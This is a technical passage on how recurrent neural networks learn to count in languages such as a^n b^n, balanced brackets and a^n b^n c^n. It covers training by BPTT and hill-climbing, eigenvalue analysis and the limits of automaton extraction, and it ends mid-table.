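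In all three rows where no network succeeded, the cross-connections were frozen and the input weights were free to change. In every row where BPTT could adjust the cross-connections, some networks succeeded. This agrees with the correlations that Bodén and colleagues later found, which show that the right values of the cross-connections depend on the weight from the a input. The starting weights may also have mattered. The four copied recurrent weights had sizes between 3.4 and 11.7, so the failed networks combined large fixed connections with small random input weights. All the copied weights came from a single network, and another network's weights might have given different success rates.

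With the whole hidden layer frozen, BPTT only had to place the threshold line, and the fastest network did this within 70 strings. But the line did not stay in place and often misclassified the longer strings. Tonkes and colleagues believed that the short strings, which were more numerous, pulled the line towards the saddle point of F_b.

The linear model suggests why the line would move that way. Strings of depth 1 and 2 do not limit how close the line can be to the saddle. Training on them can reduce the error by moving the line away from their finishing states and towards the saddle, until longer strings cross it two b's early.

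The solution did not last, whichever weights were frozen. Even the best network passed only 94 of its 10,000 tests, less than 1%.

### Hill-climbing on depth

For their second experiment, Tonkes and colleagues chose an algorithm that compares networks by depth first and uses the squared error only to break ties. They removed one of the two output units, which left thirteen weights. The algorithm works as follows:

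1. Give every weight a random starting value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Make a copy of the network and add a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each of its weights.
3. Find the depth N that the current network reaches. If the copy reaches a greater depth, it replaces the current network.
4. If the copy also reaches exactly N, compare the two networks' squared errors on the string of depth N + 1. The copy replaces the current network if its error is smaller.
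5. Otherwise discard the copy. Return to step 2.

Unlike BPTT, this search cannot lose a solution, because the depth can never fall. While the depth stays the same, the error on the next string guides the search.

Three preliminary runs all passed depth 30. Tonkes and colleagues then made 50 runs of 100,000 generations each, choosing that length to be comparable to the number of weight updates in their BPTT runs. Eighteen of the 50 runs reached depth 12, their threshold for success. The next table sorts the final networks by the signs of their two self-weights.

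| Self-weights | Behaviour | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | monotonic | 13 | 11 |
| Both negative | oscillating | 21 | 6 |
| One of each | about half monotonic, half oscillating | 11 | 1 |
| Not classified (predicted no string correctly) | – | 5 | 0 |

The search produced more networks with two negative self-weights than with two positive ones, but 85% of the networks with positive self-weights succeeded, compared with 29% of those with negative self-weights. The best network reached a depth of 53. In one monotonic network, a single random change raised the depth from 33 to 45. Wiles and colleagues later gave a different example, in which the depth jumped from 42 to 49.

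### Counting with two attractors

One of the preliminary runs produced a monotonic network in which F_a and F_b each had an attractor and F_b had no saddle point. The state moves towards F_a's attractor during the a's, then towards F_b's attractor, across the threshold line, during the b's. BPTT had found this kind of solution before, in the depth-8 network of *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, but the new network passed depth 30.

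Like the earlier network, this one has a maximum count, which depends on how many b's it takes for F_b to move the state from the attractor of F_a to the threshold. For the network to pass depth 30, F_b must therefore take more than 30 steps to cover a short distance. It must also spread apart the states left by different numbers of a's, although it has no repeller.

A single unit can do both if it is just past a saddle-node bifurcation, where an attractor and a repeller have merged and vanished. To illustrate this possible mechanism, the table shows how long a unit with self-weight 6 takes to fall from 0.95 to below 0.5 at several biases. It does not use the 1998 weights, which Tonkes and colleagues did not publish for their monotonic networks.

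| Bias | Steps to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| -3.50 | 16 |
| -3.45 | 27 |
| -3.42 | about 80 |
| -3.41 | never |

At a bias of -3.41, the unit's activation settles at an upper attractor. At -3.45 the attractor is gone, but the activation slows to about 0.006 per step near 0.79 before speeding up again. Two states that are 0.006 apart in this slow region are 0.09 apart fifteen steps later. The unit can therefore magnify small differences while the network reads b's, even without a repelling fixed point. For the whole network to count, the spacing of the states after different numbers of a's would also have to match the spacing along this path.

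### Counting with one unit

Another preliminary run, using a slight variant of the algorithm, produced a solution nobody had seen before. In it, one hidden unit oscillates during both the a's and the b's and does all the counting, while the other switches between the two modes.

The earlier single-unit example with self-weight -6 shows how this is possible. Its slopes under the two symbols are -1.5 and about -0.7, which give nearly matching rates.

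However, the unit cannot count to every depth on its own. Its two fixed points are at different activations, because two different biases cannot leave the same activation unchanged. The first b therefore causes a misalignment that Rodriguez's second criterion rules out. A second unit can solve this by storing the previous symbol, so that the first b shifts the counting unit by a different amount than later b's do.

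Only one of the 18 successful runs ended with self-weights of opposite signs, as this network had, and Tonkes and colleagues do not say whether that run's network counted the same way.

### How much the order of the strings helped

These results show that a two-unit network can go beyond the small gains of 1995. Wiles and Elman had already reached depth 85 by adjusting weights by hand, but hill-climbing reached depth 53 from random weights. Stephan Chalup and Alan Blair, who was one of the 1998 authors, repeated the procedure with their own program and reported similar results on a^n b^n in *Hill Climbing in Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning the anbncn Language*.

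The depths are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. According to Chalup and Blair's *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks* (2003), the 1998 experiments always presented the strings in increasing order (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). The network carries its state from one string to the next, so each string had only one possible starting state. In a shuffled stream, a string can follow any other, and the network has to predict it correctly from all the resulting states.

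Chalup and Blair changed the order of the strings repeatedly during training. Their networks had two hidden units and additional connections from the inputs to the outputs, and 24 of 30 runs learned a^n b^n to depth 8. They then tested some of the networks on 200 different orderings. In a run they describe in detail, a network trained to depth 9 also handled depth 10 in every ordering, but depth 11 in only 7.6% of them. A network trained to depth 13 handled depth 14 in every ordering and depth 15 in 99.4%. Across all their experiments, they almost never saw a network generalize many levels deeper in every ordering. They did not train beyond depth 20, so they did not test whether a jump like the one from 33 to 45 would hold when the strings were reordered.

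### Whether BPTT favours oscillation

All of the roughly 200 successful BPTT networks that Bodén and colleagues examined oscillated, whereas at least 11 of the 18 successful hill-climbing networks were monotonic. The tendency to oscillate therefore comes at least partly from the training method, not just the task or architecture.

Hill-climbing also started from smaller weights and introduced longer strings gradually, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient. The gradual schedule seems to matter. When Chalup and Blair used hill-climbing on the harder language a^n b^n c^n, 17 of 23 successful networks trained on gradually longer strings had only positive self-weights, compared with 1 of 10 trained at full length from the start.

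Starting weights matter too. Batali showed this in 1994 with the evolved networks described earlier, which learned a monotonic counter. The average prediction error per character was 0.244 in randomly started networks and 0.179 in the evolved ones. For the best network, the difference was smaller, 0.168 against 0.151. Batali measured error instead of depth, so these figures do not show how far the evolved networks could count.

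In a second experiment, Batali evolved starting weights for 36 related languages, in which some symbols raise a count, others lower it and the rest leave it alone. The languages differed in which symbols did which, so a network could not inherit the solution to any one of them. Before any training, an evolved network already predicted the end of the string whenever its single recurrent activation was near zero, which represented an empty counter. It had inherited this link but still had to learn how each symbol affected the count.

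### What the jumps show

From about depth 15, the networks typically gained two or three levels at a time, even though hill-climbing rewards improvement only on the next string. Tonkes and colleagues took this as a sign that recurrent networks may be biased towards solutions unlike those of finite-state machines. If the networks were storing memorized strings in a table, there would be no reason to expect several new entries at once.

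The counting mechanism is enough to explain the jumps. In the linear model of an oscillating network, the permitted misalignment shrinks by a factor of |μ| with each level, where μ is the eigenvalue for the b's. Suppose a random change brings the misalignment within the range for depth N + 1, and every value in that range is equally likely. The chance that it is also within the range for N + 2 is 1/|μ|, for N + 3 it is 1/|μ|², and so on. The average gain is then

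```
1 + 1/|μ| + 1/|μ|² + ...  =  |μ| / (|μ| - 1)
```

The formula gives 3.4 levels for |μ| = 1.42, the average in Bodén and Blair's sample, and 11 for |μ| = 1.1. It does not apply to a network with two attractors, but the single falling unit suggests that large jumps are possible there too. Changing the unit's bias by 0.03, three times the standard deviation of one random change, raised its number of steps from 27 to about 80.

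The jumps are therefore good evidence that the networks count, but they only weakly support a bias towards non-regular languages. Because a two-attractor network has a maximum count, a finite-state machine can reproduce its behaviour exactly. The same is true of a misaligned oscillating network, like the earlier example that settled on ten b's.

Wiles and colleagues defend a weaker version of the claim. A machine with 100 states can describe a network that reaches depth 49, but that description does not explain why a network trained to one depth succeeded at greater depths. They call data "essentially context-free" if it is simpler to describe as part of a context-free language than as part of a regular one. They concede that simplicity depends on the framework used for the description.

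Training on a regular language tests the bias more directly, because a finite-state solution exists. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained seven networks with two state units on small sets of strings for which machines of at most five states exist. They approximated each trained network by a finite-state machine at two resolutions and took rapid growth in the number of states as a sign of a non-regular language. By this measure, five of the seven were non-regular when they first learned their data. Two of the five became regular with further training, and the other three were still non-regular after 10,000 passes through the data.

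Blair and Pollack stress that their test is empirical and does not prove that a language is non-regular. They also note that the training sets were sparse and that fuller ones might have led the networks to regular solutions.

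## Brackets, palindromes and a^n b^n c^n

In a^n b^n the count rises once and then falls once, so a network that matches contraction to expansion might have a solution that works only for this language. Researchers tested the mechanism on three harder kinds of string. In nested brackets the count rises and falls repeatedly, in a simple palindrome the network has to keep one count while using another, and in a^n b^n c^n it has to use the same count twice.

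### Nested brackets

In the language of balanced brackets, a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. For example, the string aabaabbb is (()(())). The strings of a^n b^n are those with all the opening brackets first. In other strings an a can follow a b, so a network can be expected to predict only the end of the string. One counter is enough for this, because the string ends when no brackets are open.

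According to *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, the depth-16 network correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb, although Rodriguez had trained it only on a^n b^n. He calls the result striking but gives no success rate for bracket strings in general, and the count in this one never goes above 3.

Reciprocal maps make such a result possible. In the one-dimensional counter described earlier, each b exactly undoes an a, so the distance from the fixed point depends only on the number of open brackets, not on the order of the symbols. In the trained networks, F_a and F_b have different fixed points, so the network has to transfer the count to a different part of the state space whenever the symbol changes. Training on a^n b^n teaches it to do this when a changes to b, but b changes to a only between strings, when there is no count to transfer.

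A network can therefore be perfect on a^n b^n and still fail on brackets. The exact two-unit linear counter is an example. It has no connection from h2 to h1, so an a that follows a b always sets h1 to 0.75, the value for one open bracket. On aabaabbb the counter predicts the end of the string one b too early. Adding a connection from h2 to h1 with a weight of -0.5 solves the problem:

```
h1(t) = f( -0.5·h1(t-1) - 0.5·h2(t-1) + 0.75·A(t) )
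h2(t) = f( -2·h1(t-1)   - 2·h2(t-1)   + 1.5·B(t)  )
```

| Input | start | a | a | b | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Open brackets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At least one activation is always 0, and the sum h1 + h2 depends only on the number of open brackets.

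Bodén and Blair take the general condition from the 1999 paper by Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman. The saddle point of F_b must lie on the line through the attractor of F_a along which F_a contracts fastest. This is the counterpart of the second criterion for a^n b^n, with the two maps exchanged. Of the two counters, only the new one meets this condition.

An SRN can sometimes meet this condition without any training on brackets. Let p be the attractor of F_a and q the saddle point of F_b, and suppose that the first b takes the network exactly from p to q. F_b then maps both p and q to q, because q is a fixed point of F_b. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the hidden units must receive the same recurrent input from p as from q. F_a uses the same recurrent weights and maps p to itself, so it also maps q to p.

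With two hidden units, this can happen only if both units receive multiples of a single weighted sum of h1 and h2. That sum then acts as a one-dimensional counter with the same fixed point under both symbols, and matched rates are enough to handle brackets in any order. In the corrected linear counter, the sum is h1 + h2, which is 0.5 at both fixed points. Rodriguez's network may have been close to this ideal case, which would require its smaller eigenvalues to be near 0, but he did not publish them.

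Other SRNs that count well are far from it. In the network from Wiles and colleagues' chapter, the smaller eigenvalues are -0.395 and -0.349. Reconstructing its weights from the published fixed points and eigenvalues suggests that an a at the saddle point would send the first unit's activation to about 0.9, whereas the attractor is at 0.44. The network would respond to that a almost as if it were the first symbol of a new string, and would lose the count.

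Even a network close to the ideal should have trouble with strings that switch often between a's and b's while many brackets are open. Suppose every change from a to b adds the same small error to the displacement. If k brackets are still open after that b, the rest of the string contains k more b's than a's, so with matched rates it multiplies the error by |μ|^k, where μ is the eigenvalue for the b's. Ten changes at the same k therefore produce ten times the error of one. With Rodriguez's μ of -1.455, a tenfold error reduces the depth the network can handle by about six levels.

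### Training on brackets

Bodén and Blair trained their second-order networks on brackets after the networks had learned a^n b^n, and compared the oscillating networks with the spiralling ones. They first trained the successful networks further on a^n b^n with a small learning rate and recorded the greatest depth each one reached.

They then trained 20 networks of each type on up to 20,000 bracket strings. Most of the training strings resembled a^n b^n, while the test strings had more brackets that opened and closed partway through. The last two rows of the table come from ten networks of each type that had passed a first test of 20 strings.

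| | Oscillating | Spiralling |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth on a^n b^n | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Greatest depth on a^n b^n | 29 | 19 |
| Passed the first bracket test, best training settings | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average score on 100 further bracket strings | 78 | 52 |
| Best score on those strings | 100 | 91 |

Every network kept the type of solution it had found for a^n b^n, so the counting dynamics transferred to brackets, the harder language. Bodén and Blair also trained 300 networks on brackets from small random weights, and none succeeded.

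The oscillating networks generalized better on both languages, which Bodén and Blair found at odds with the geometry. A spiralling network looks better suited to brackets because its two fixed points are on average only 0.05 apart, so its state needs little adjustment when the symbol changes.

The published eigenvalues, which average 0.48 ± 0.83i for F_a and 0.61 ± 1.08i for F_b, suggest a reason. A complex eigenvalue rotates the state around the fixed point by its angle and multiplies the distance from that point by its absolute value. Both angles are close to 60 degrees, so the state takes about six symbols to go round once, and the turns in opposite directions cancel well. The changes in distance cancel less well, since the absolute values average 0.97 and 1.27 and their product is 1.23, compared with 0.96 for the oscillating networks.

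Near the fixed points, an a followed by a b would leave the count unchanged but increase the distance by about 23%. Three such pairs would nearly double it. The spiralling networks still count past 10 on a^n b^n, so the curvature of the maps must make up for some of the mismatch further out. A bracket string can move the state back and forth many times near the centre, where the curvature helps less.

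### Storing one count while using another

Rodriguez and Wiles trained networks on strings of the form a^n b^m B^m A^n, such as aabbbBBBAA. The second half mirrors the first in capital letters, so the rest of the string is predictable once the first capital appears. The network has to retain n while it counts the b's up and the B's down.

Before training any networks, they designed a linear solution with five variables. One variable counts the a's, and when the first b arrives, another copies the result and holds it until the A's begin. On aaabbBBAAA, the stored value stays at 0.875 through bbBB. They also noted that the variable for the a's could instead keep counting up during the b's and then count down by the same amount during the B's.

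Rodriguez and Wiles trained networks with five hidden units on 68 strings with n + m no greater than 12, using backpropagation through time (BPTT) over 24 steps. About half the networks learned to predict the changes of symbol, but few generalized to longer strings, and none learned the whole training set. The best network made one error on each of 28 training strings and got the other 40 right. It also correctly processed a^9 b^9 B^9 A^9, which is twelve symbols longer than any training string. No training string had nine a's followed by more than three b's.

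This network counted the b's and B's in the familiar way, in the plane of two hidden units, with nearly reciprocal eigenvalues at an attractor of F_b and a saddle point of F_B. But Rodriguez and Wiles found no unit that held the number of a's during this count. Instead, the final a affected the path that followed. In their plot, the states after the last B clustered by n, for values of m up to 10.

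The linear model shows why the information survives. Suppose the run of a's shifts the starting point of the b's by a small amount x that depends on n. If λ and μ are now the eigenvalues for b and B, the shift after m b's and m B's is

```
(λμ)^m · x  ≈  x
```

The b's shrink the shift and the B's restore it, for any m. The language a^n b^n requires matched rates so that strings finish in the same place, and these rates also let the network preserve a difference in where the strings started. But while the b's are shrinking the shift, a string such as a^9 b^9 needs about as fine a resolution as a single count of 18 would at similar rates.

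After the last B, states that represent the same n move closer together as the network reads the A's. Rodriguez and Wiles compared the state after a^5 AA with the states after a^5 b^m B^m AA for m from 2 to 10. The differences, summed over all five units, were only 0.070 to 0.079. From there the network counted down the A's in much the same way with or without b's in the middle.

In this arrangement, the states after the last B must lie on one side of the threshold line for every n so that the network can predict the first A, but they must also stay apart so that it can remember n. For n = 2 and n = 4, the states fell on the wrong side, and the network missed the change from B to A. It still predicted the end of these strings correctly, so it had retained the number of a's.

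Rodriguez (2001) extended the analysis to more tasks in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*. One network stored information much as an explicit memory would, and others stored it in small, context-dependent displacements. He described the result as a set of interdependent counters. Replying in *Learning Nonregular Languages*, Schmidhuber, Gers and Eck (2002) pointed out that these networks had trained on sequences not much longer than ten symbols and often did poorly on much longer ones.

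### Counting up and down at once

The language a^n b^n c^n contains abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on. A pushdown automaton can match the b's to the a's by popping its stack, but then it has nothing left to match the c's against. The language is context-sensitive, one class above the context-free languages in the Chomsky hierarchy.

In 1999 Chalup and Blair trained an SRN with three hidden units on a^n b^n c^n by hill-climbing. They introduced longer strings one at a time, in a fixed order. Training got stuck at depth 5, so they changed the order slightly, and the network reached depth 9 before getting stuck again. When they returned to the original order, it quickly reached depth 12. A version of the algorithm that reordered the strings automatically later took it to depth 15.

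The depth-12 network counts the a's by approaching an attractor. During the b's, its state moves away from a repeller along one direction, which counts down the a's and shows when the first c is due. At the same time, the state approaches an attractor along another direction, which counts up the b's. The network then counts down from this second number during the c's.

Bodén and Wiles (2000), in *Context-free and context-sensitive dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained second-order networks on a^n b^n c^n with BPTT, and some succeeded with two state units. During the b's, a network can use a single saddle point of F_b to count down the a's along the repelling direction and count up the b's along the attracting one. In a^n b^n, the attracting direction only helps to bring the state across from the a's. In a^n b^n c^n, the state must approach the saddle point along this direction slowly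 enough to retain a count for the c's.

Wiles and colleagues give the eigenvalues of a two-unit network of this kind:

| What the network counts | Eigenvalue counting up | Eigenvalue counting down | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then down during the b's | -0.725 (a) | -1.42 (b) | 1.03 |
| b's, then down during the c's | -0.762 (b) | -1.34 (c) | 1.02 |

Both products are close to 1. Wiles and colleagues say the pattern held over many training runs. If the two counters were perfectly aligned, the formula for mismatched rates would put their limits at about depth 25 and depth 29. Rounding in the published eigenvalues could move these estimates by several levels.

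The next table traces aaaabbbbcccc with these eigenvalues, assuming that each counter starts with a displacement of 1 and that the network carries displacements over unchanged when the symbol changes.

| Step within each run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: counting up the a's | -0.725 | 0.526 | -0.381 | 0.276 |
| b: counting down the a's | 0.276 | -0.392 | 0.557 | -0.791 |
| b: counting up the b's | 1 | -0.762 | 0.581 | -0.442 |
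| c: counting down the b's | -0.442 | 0.593 | -0.794 | 1.065 |

On the fourth b, the displacement in the second row crosses the threshold, and the network predicts c. On the fourth c, the displacement in the last row crosses the threshold, and the network predicts the first a of the next string. With n = 5, the corresponding values are -0.814 and 1.087, so strings of both lengths finish in nearly the same places.

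When the network reads the first c, it has to carry over the count of b's and discard the other displacement, which has grown large by then. It can do this because that displacement is nearly the same for every n, so the alignment of the fixed points can compensate for it. The second eigenvalue at the fixed point for c is only 0.0488, so any displacement outside the repelling direction shrinks quickly.

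According to their abstract, Bodén and Wiles found solutions that generalized well beyond the training data, but learning was unreliable. Chalup and Blair (2003) found weaker generalization in the hill-climbing networks they examined. Some could predict strings two or three levels deeper in certain orderings, but none managed even one level deeper in every ordering they tested.

A network can also process this language without matched contraction and expansion. The state of one of the 2003 networks moved almost monotonically, away from a repeller on each of the three symbols. Chalup and Blair say this network relies on nonlinear dynamics to turn a corner during the b's.

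### Which languages are hard for these networks

Wiles and colleagues argue that the dynamics for a^n b^n extend naturally to a^n b^n c^n, contrary to what the Chomsky hierarchy implies. Chalup and Blair concluded more cautiously in 1999 that the right complexity classes for dynamical systems may differ from those for symbolic machines.

There is good evidence that the mechanisms are similar, but a^n b^n c^n was still considerably harder to learn. Wiles and colleagues report that SRNs seemed unable to learn it by BPTT. Chalup and Blair later compared it directly with a^n b^(2n), a context-free language with two b's for every a, by training the same three-unit architecture on each language by hill-climbing. Within a million passes through the training sequence, 20 of 30 networks learned a^n b^(2n) to depth 8, compared with 17 of 40 for a^n b^n c^n. Among all successful runs, the median number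 of passes was about 42,000 for a^n b^(2n) and 775,000 for a^n b^n c^n, so for this pair the order of difficulty matches the Chomsky hierarchy.

Palindromes whose first half can be any sequence of a's and b's are context-free, but counting the symbols is not enough, because the network has to remember their order. In *Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing*, Tabor (2003) proposed a different measure of difficulty, the number of states a machine must distinguish as strings get longer.

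The table applies this idea to the stage of each string where the network must store the most information. For the two palindrome languages, depth means the length of the first half.

| Language | Chomsky class | What to remember | Cases to distinguish, up to depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | context-free | one count | 12 |
| Balanced brackets | context-free | one count | 12 |
| a^n b^m B^m A^n | context-free | two counts | 78 |
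| a^n b^n c^n | context-sensitive | two counts | 78 |
| Palindromes with a's and b's in any order | context-free | the whole sequence | 8,190 |

The growth for a^n b^n c^n is quadratic, because during the b's the network must track both how many b's remain and how many c's will follow. Tabor incorrectly describes it as linear, like the growth for a^n b^n. The important contrast is with the last row, where each additional symbol doubles the number of possible sequences.

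The recurrent networks had done much worse on languages of this last type. Tabor reports that Rodriguez's 2001 network got only 39 of 114 mixed sequences right. There are 114 sequences of up to six symbols that contain both a and b, so the test probably covered all of them.

The contraction rates of the counting networks help explain the difficulty. Suppose the network stores a sequence as a point on a line, and each symbol shrinks the whole range to 0.7 of its length. The points for sequences ending in a then cover 70% of the line, as do the points for sequences ending in b, so the two sets must overlap. A point in the overlap does not show which symbol came last. A counter avoids this because it pushes only one kind of symbol.

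A stack for two symbols needs a stronger contraction towards two separate places. Bodén and Blair describe an encoding by Siegelmann and Sontag that stores a stack of 0's and 1's as a number z between 0 and 1:

```
push 0:  z → z/4 + 1/4        pop 0:  z → 4z - 1
push 1:  z → z/4 + 3/4        pop 1:  z → 4z - 3
```

After a push of 0, z is between 1/4 and 1/2, and after a push of 1 it is at least 3/4, so the top symbol can always be read from z. Pushing shrinks the distance, and popping expands it by the same factor. If the machine only ever pushes 0, z approaches 1/3, and the stack becomes a counter like those the SRNs learned, though a monotonic one.

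Tabor designed a network around such encodings. Two linear hidden units store the stack, and the input symbol sets the weight of each unit's connection to itself, so one symbol can contract the state and another can expand it. Three more hidden units respond to regions of the two units' state space and feed the outputs. To train the network, Tabor tried a small change in each weight in both directions, kept the change that reduced the error most, and repeated.

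Tabor used two languages with exponential growth and trained 15 networks on each. Nine networks learned all the sentences of up to nine words in the first language, and eleven learned all those of up to six words in the second. The successful networks made very few errors on new sentences, which had 12 to 15 words in the first language and 8 to 10 in the second. He traced these errors to a slight mismatch between pushing and popping, because training had not made the expansion an exact inverse of the contraction.

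## What automaton extraction reports about a counting network

The analyses of counting networks describe a network by the maps that update its state. Automaton extraction, the more common method in the early 1990s, describes it by a list of states and the transitions between them. According to *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, an analyst can treat regions of the state space as the states of a machine when the language is regular, but a language that requires counting needs a different account. An extraction program will still run on a counting network and return a finite machine that is correct for many strings.

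### Cells and counts

With unlimited precision, a hypothetical network with the following properties would count correctly at every depth. Its eigenvalue is -0.7 for the a's and -1/0.7 for the b's, and the displacement starts at 0.4. The alignment is exact, and the first b carries the displacement over unchanged. An analyst who does not know that the network counts perfectly divides the state space into cells 0.01 wide and records which cells the state visits.

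After n a's, the displacement is 0.4·(-0.7)^n. The states for n and n + 1 lie on opposite sides of the fixed point, so the states most likely to share a cell are those for n and n + 2. The distance between them is

```
0.4·0.7^n - 0.4·0.7^(n+2)  =  0.204·0.7^n
```

This is 0.012 for n = 8 and 0.008 for n = 9. The two states always fall into different cells up to n = 8, but from n = 9 they can share a cell, depending on where the cell boundaries lie.

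If a cell boundary passes through each fixed point, 11 and 13 are the first counts to share a cell. If the extraction program continues from only the first network state it finds in each cell, the extracted machine reaches the same state after 13 a's as after 11, the same state after 14 as after 12, and so on, alternating between two states. The machine predicts the right number of b's for up to 12 a's, and after any longer run it predicts either 11 or 12.

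| Cell width | First n that can share a cell with n + 2 | Depth the machine reaches | States in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 25 | 50 |

Making the cells ten times narrower adds about 6.5 counts, or 13 states, to the extracted machine, and this growth has no limit. The network makes no errors at any of these depths, so the depth at which the machine fails depends only on the cell width.

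A program that followed every state in a cell, instead of only the first, would have a different problem. The extracted machine would have two possible next states for the same state and symbol, although each state of the network has only one. During the b's, for example, one cell holds the displacements -0.0079 and -0.0039, which stand for different numbers of remaining b's. One more b takes them to 0.0113 and 0.0055, which are in different cells.

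### What the list of states leaves out

In the hypothetical network, each state in the run of a's is the previous state multiplied by -0.7. The machine's transition table lists each step separately, so it doesn't show that the step from the third state to the fourth follows the same rule as the step from the seventh to the eighth. An analyst who kept the coordinates of the cells could notice the constant ratio and recover the rule, but that would be Rodriguez's kind of analysis, using the extraction program only to collect the data.

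The table also predicts poorly how the network will handle untested strings. If the program works from a sample of strings up to depth 10, the table has no entry for the eleventh a. If the program searches from cell to cell, it goes further, but where it stops depends partly on the width of the cells. The eigenvalues at least allow an estimate of the network's depth limit. For the two trained networks that reached depths 16 and 25, the linear model predicted limits of 24 and 40. These estimates are too high, but they require only two numbers per network and rank the networks correctly.

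The machine also doesn't show how to improve the network. In the exact linear counter with a self-weight of -1.98, raising the b input weight from 1.5 to 1.505 increased the depth from 7 to 13. Machines extracted before and after the change would differ by about twelve states, but they wouldn't show which weight caused the difference. Rodriguez's second criterion leads directly to that weight, because the b input weight affects where the first b sends the attractor of F_a.

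The machines in the table have 24, 36 and 50 states, but they all share a pattern in which a chain of a-states, each joined to a chain of b-states, has a loop at the far end. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) use such regularities across a sequence of extracted automata to recover a context-free grammar. The networks they studied became less accurate as the nesting got deeper and matching brackets moved further apart, and the recovered grammar could help classify such strings. Because the grammar follows the general rule even where the network does not, it does not describe the network's errors.

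### Nearby states with different futures

Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can return finite-state descriptions of systems that have no finite set of states. He used the definition from automata theory, in which two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. A cell groups states that are close together now, but those states may lead to different outputs later.

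One of his examples is a map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the interval the number is in. Both 0.1 and 0.2 give A, but the map takes 0.1 to 0.2, which gives A again, and 0.2 to 0.4, which gives B. The map is deterministic, but someone who saw only the letters would find that A is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by B, and might conclude that the system was random.

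Kolen's main example is a chaotic network with three recurrent units and no input. It outputs A when the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first lay on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, so starting states that a coarse grid would treat as one produced different outputs. By the fiftieth step, the points had spread over the whole attractor. The largest distance between two points grew exponentially until it could grow no further, so a finer grid would only have delayed the split.

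A counting network is not chaotic in this way. F_b spreads states apart near its saddle point, but under a long run of b's they settle into a two-step cycle. Extraction still meets the same obstacle. However narrow the cells are, the one around the attractor of F_a contains the states reached after all sufficiently long runs of a's, and a perfect counter must follow each of those runs with a different number of b's.

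### The observer's choice of regions

Kolen's other objection concerns how an observer turns continuous motion into symbols. He imagined a point going round a circle at a constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes l if the point is in the left half and r if it is in the right half. A point that takes ten intervals to go round produces five r's, then five l's, and so on. At other speeds the two runs can differ in length by one. Together, the sequences from all speeds give a context-free language of strings with n r's followed by n l's, give or take one. Dividing the circle into three regions instead gives a context-sensitive language resembling r^n c^n l^n.

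The motion has not changed, so Kolen concluded that the complexity class comes from the observer's choice of regions. In his view, the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

In this example, a single point at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of r-and-l sentence, which a small finite-state machine can generate in any order. The higher classes appear only when the observer pools sentences from infinitely many points, some of them arbitrarily slow. A trained network, by contrast, has to handle every depth with one set of weights.

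The observer also has less freedom with the counting networks, because training fixes the threshold line that turns their states into predictions and the experimenter supplies the a's. The rotating point produces runs of equal length because the two halves of the circle are the same size, whereas in a counting network, adding an a to the input adds a b to the prediction. An experimenter can check this by changing the input.

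Kolen's argument applies to anyone who infers a language class from a network's internal activity alone, and it counts against the label "context-free" as much as against "finite-state". He thought that researchers should study recurrent networks as dynamical systems and that the vocabulary of information processing made no sense for systems with continuous states. Rodriguez and the others did study the networks as dynamical systems, but they kept words such as "counter" and "stack" for the function that the dynamics perform.

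### Clusters without training

Some of the evidence for finite states in recurrent networks came from plotting the hidden states of trained networks. Researchers found that the hidden states formed clusters, which they matched to the states of an automaton. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed that such clusters can appear before any training.

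He used the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar that psychologists had used in experiments on implicit learning. He built an SRN with two hidden units, drew every weight from a normal distribution, and fed it all the grammar's strings of up to eight symbols without training it. The network's states clustered by the last two symbols of the string. In the Reber grammar those two symbols determine the state of the machine, so the clusters corresponded to the machine's states even though the network was untrained.

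Kolen's explanation is that random weights of moderate size usually make each map contract the state space, so the latest symbol has the most effect on the resulting state and earlier symbols have progressively less.

Contraction also gives an untrained network something like a count. If F_a has an attractor and the state starts away from it, each additional a leaves the state at a new distance from the attractor, and a fine enough grid will show a long chain of separate a-states. F_b usually contracts as well, so the differences between the a-states shrink further and never affect the output. Training has to produce an F_b that enlarges these differences again.

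A long chain of cells is therefore weak evidence of counting. The usual reduction to the smallest equivalent machine helps because it would collapse the idle chain of an untrained network but keep the chain of a real counter, at least as far as the grid can separate the counter's states.

### A test for regular behaviour

The test that Blair and Pollack used to find non-regular networks relies on the growth of the extracted machine. For each second-order network, which accepted or rejected strings of 0's and 1's, they built up the states of the machine like this:

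1. Divide the states the network can reach into two regions, "accept" and "reject".
2. For each region and each symbol, find which regions its states go to next.
3. If some states in a region go to one place and some to another, split the region accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no region needs splitting.

If the extraction process stops, every region has exactly one successor for each symbol. Blair and Pollack proved that the resulting machine then reproduces the network's behaviour on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the process never stops.

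A computer cannot follow infinitely many states, so Blair and Pollack replaced the state space with a lattice of points, on which the process always ends. They used lattices of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. The seven data sets came from a 1982 study by Tomita, who had found the smallest machine for each by exhaustive search.

| Data set | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Tomita's machine |
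|---|---|---|---|
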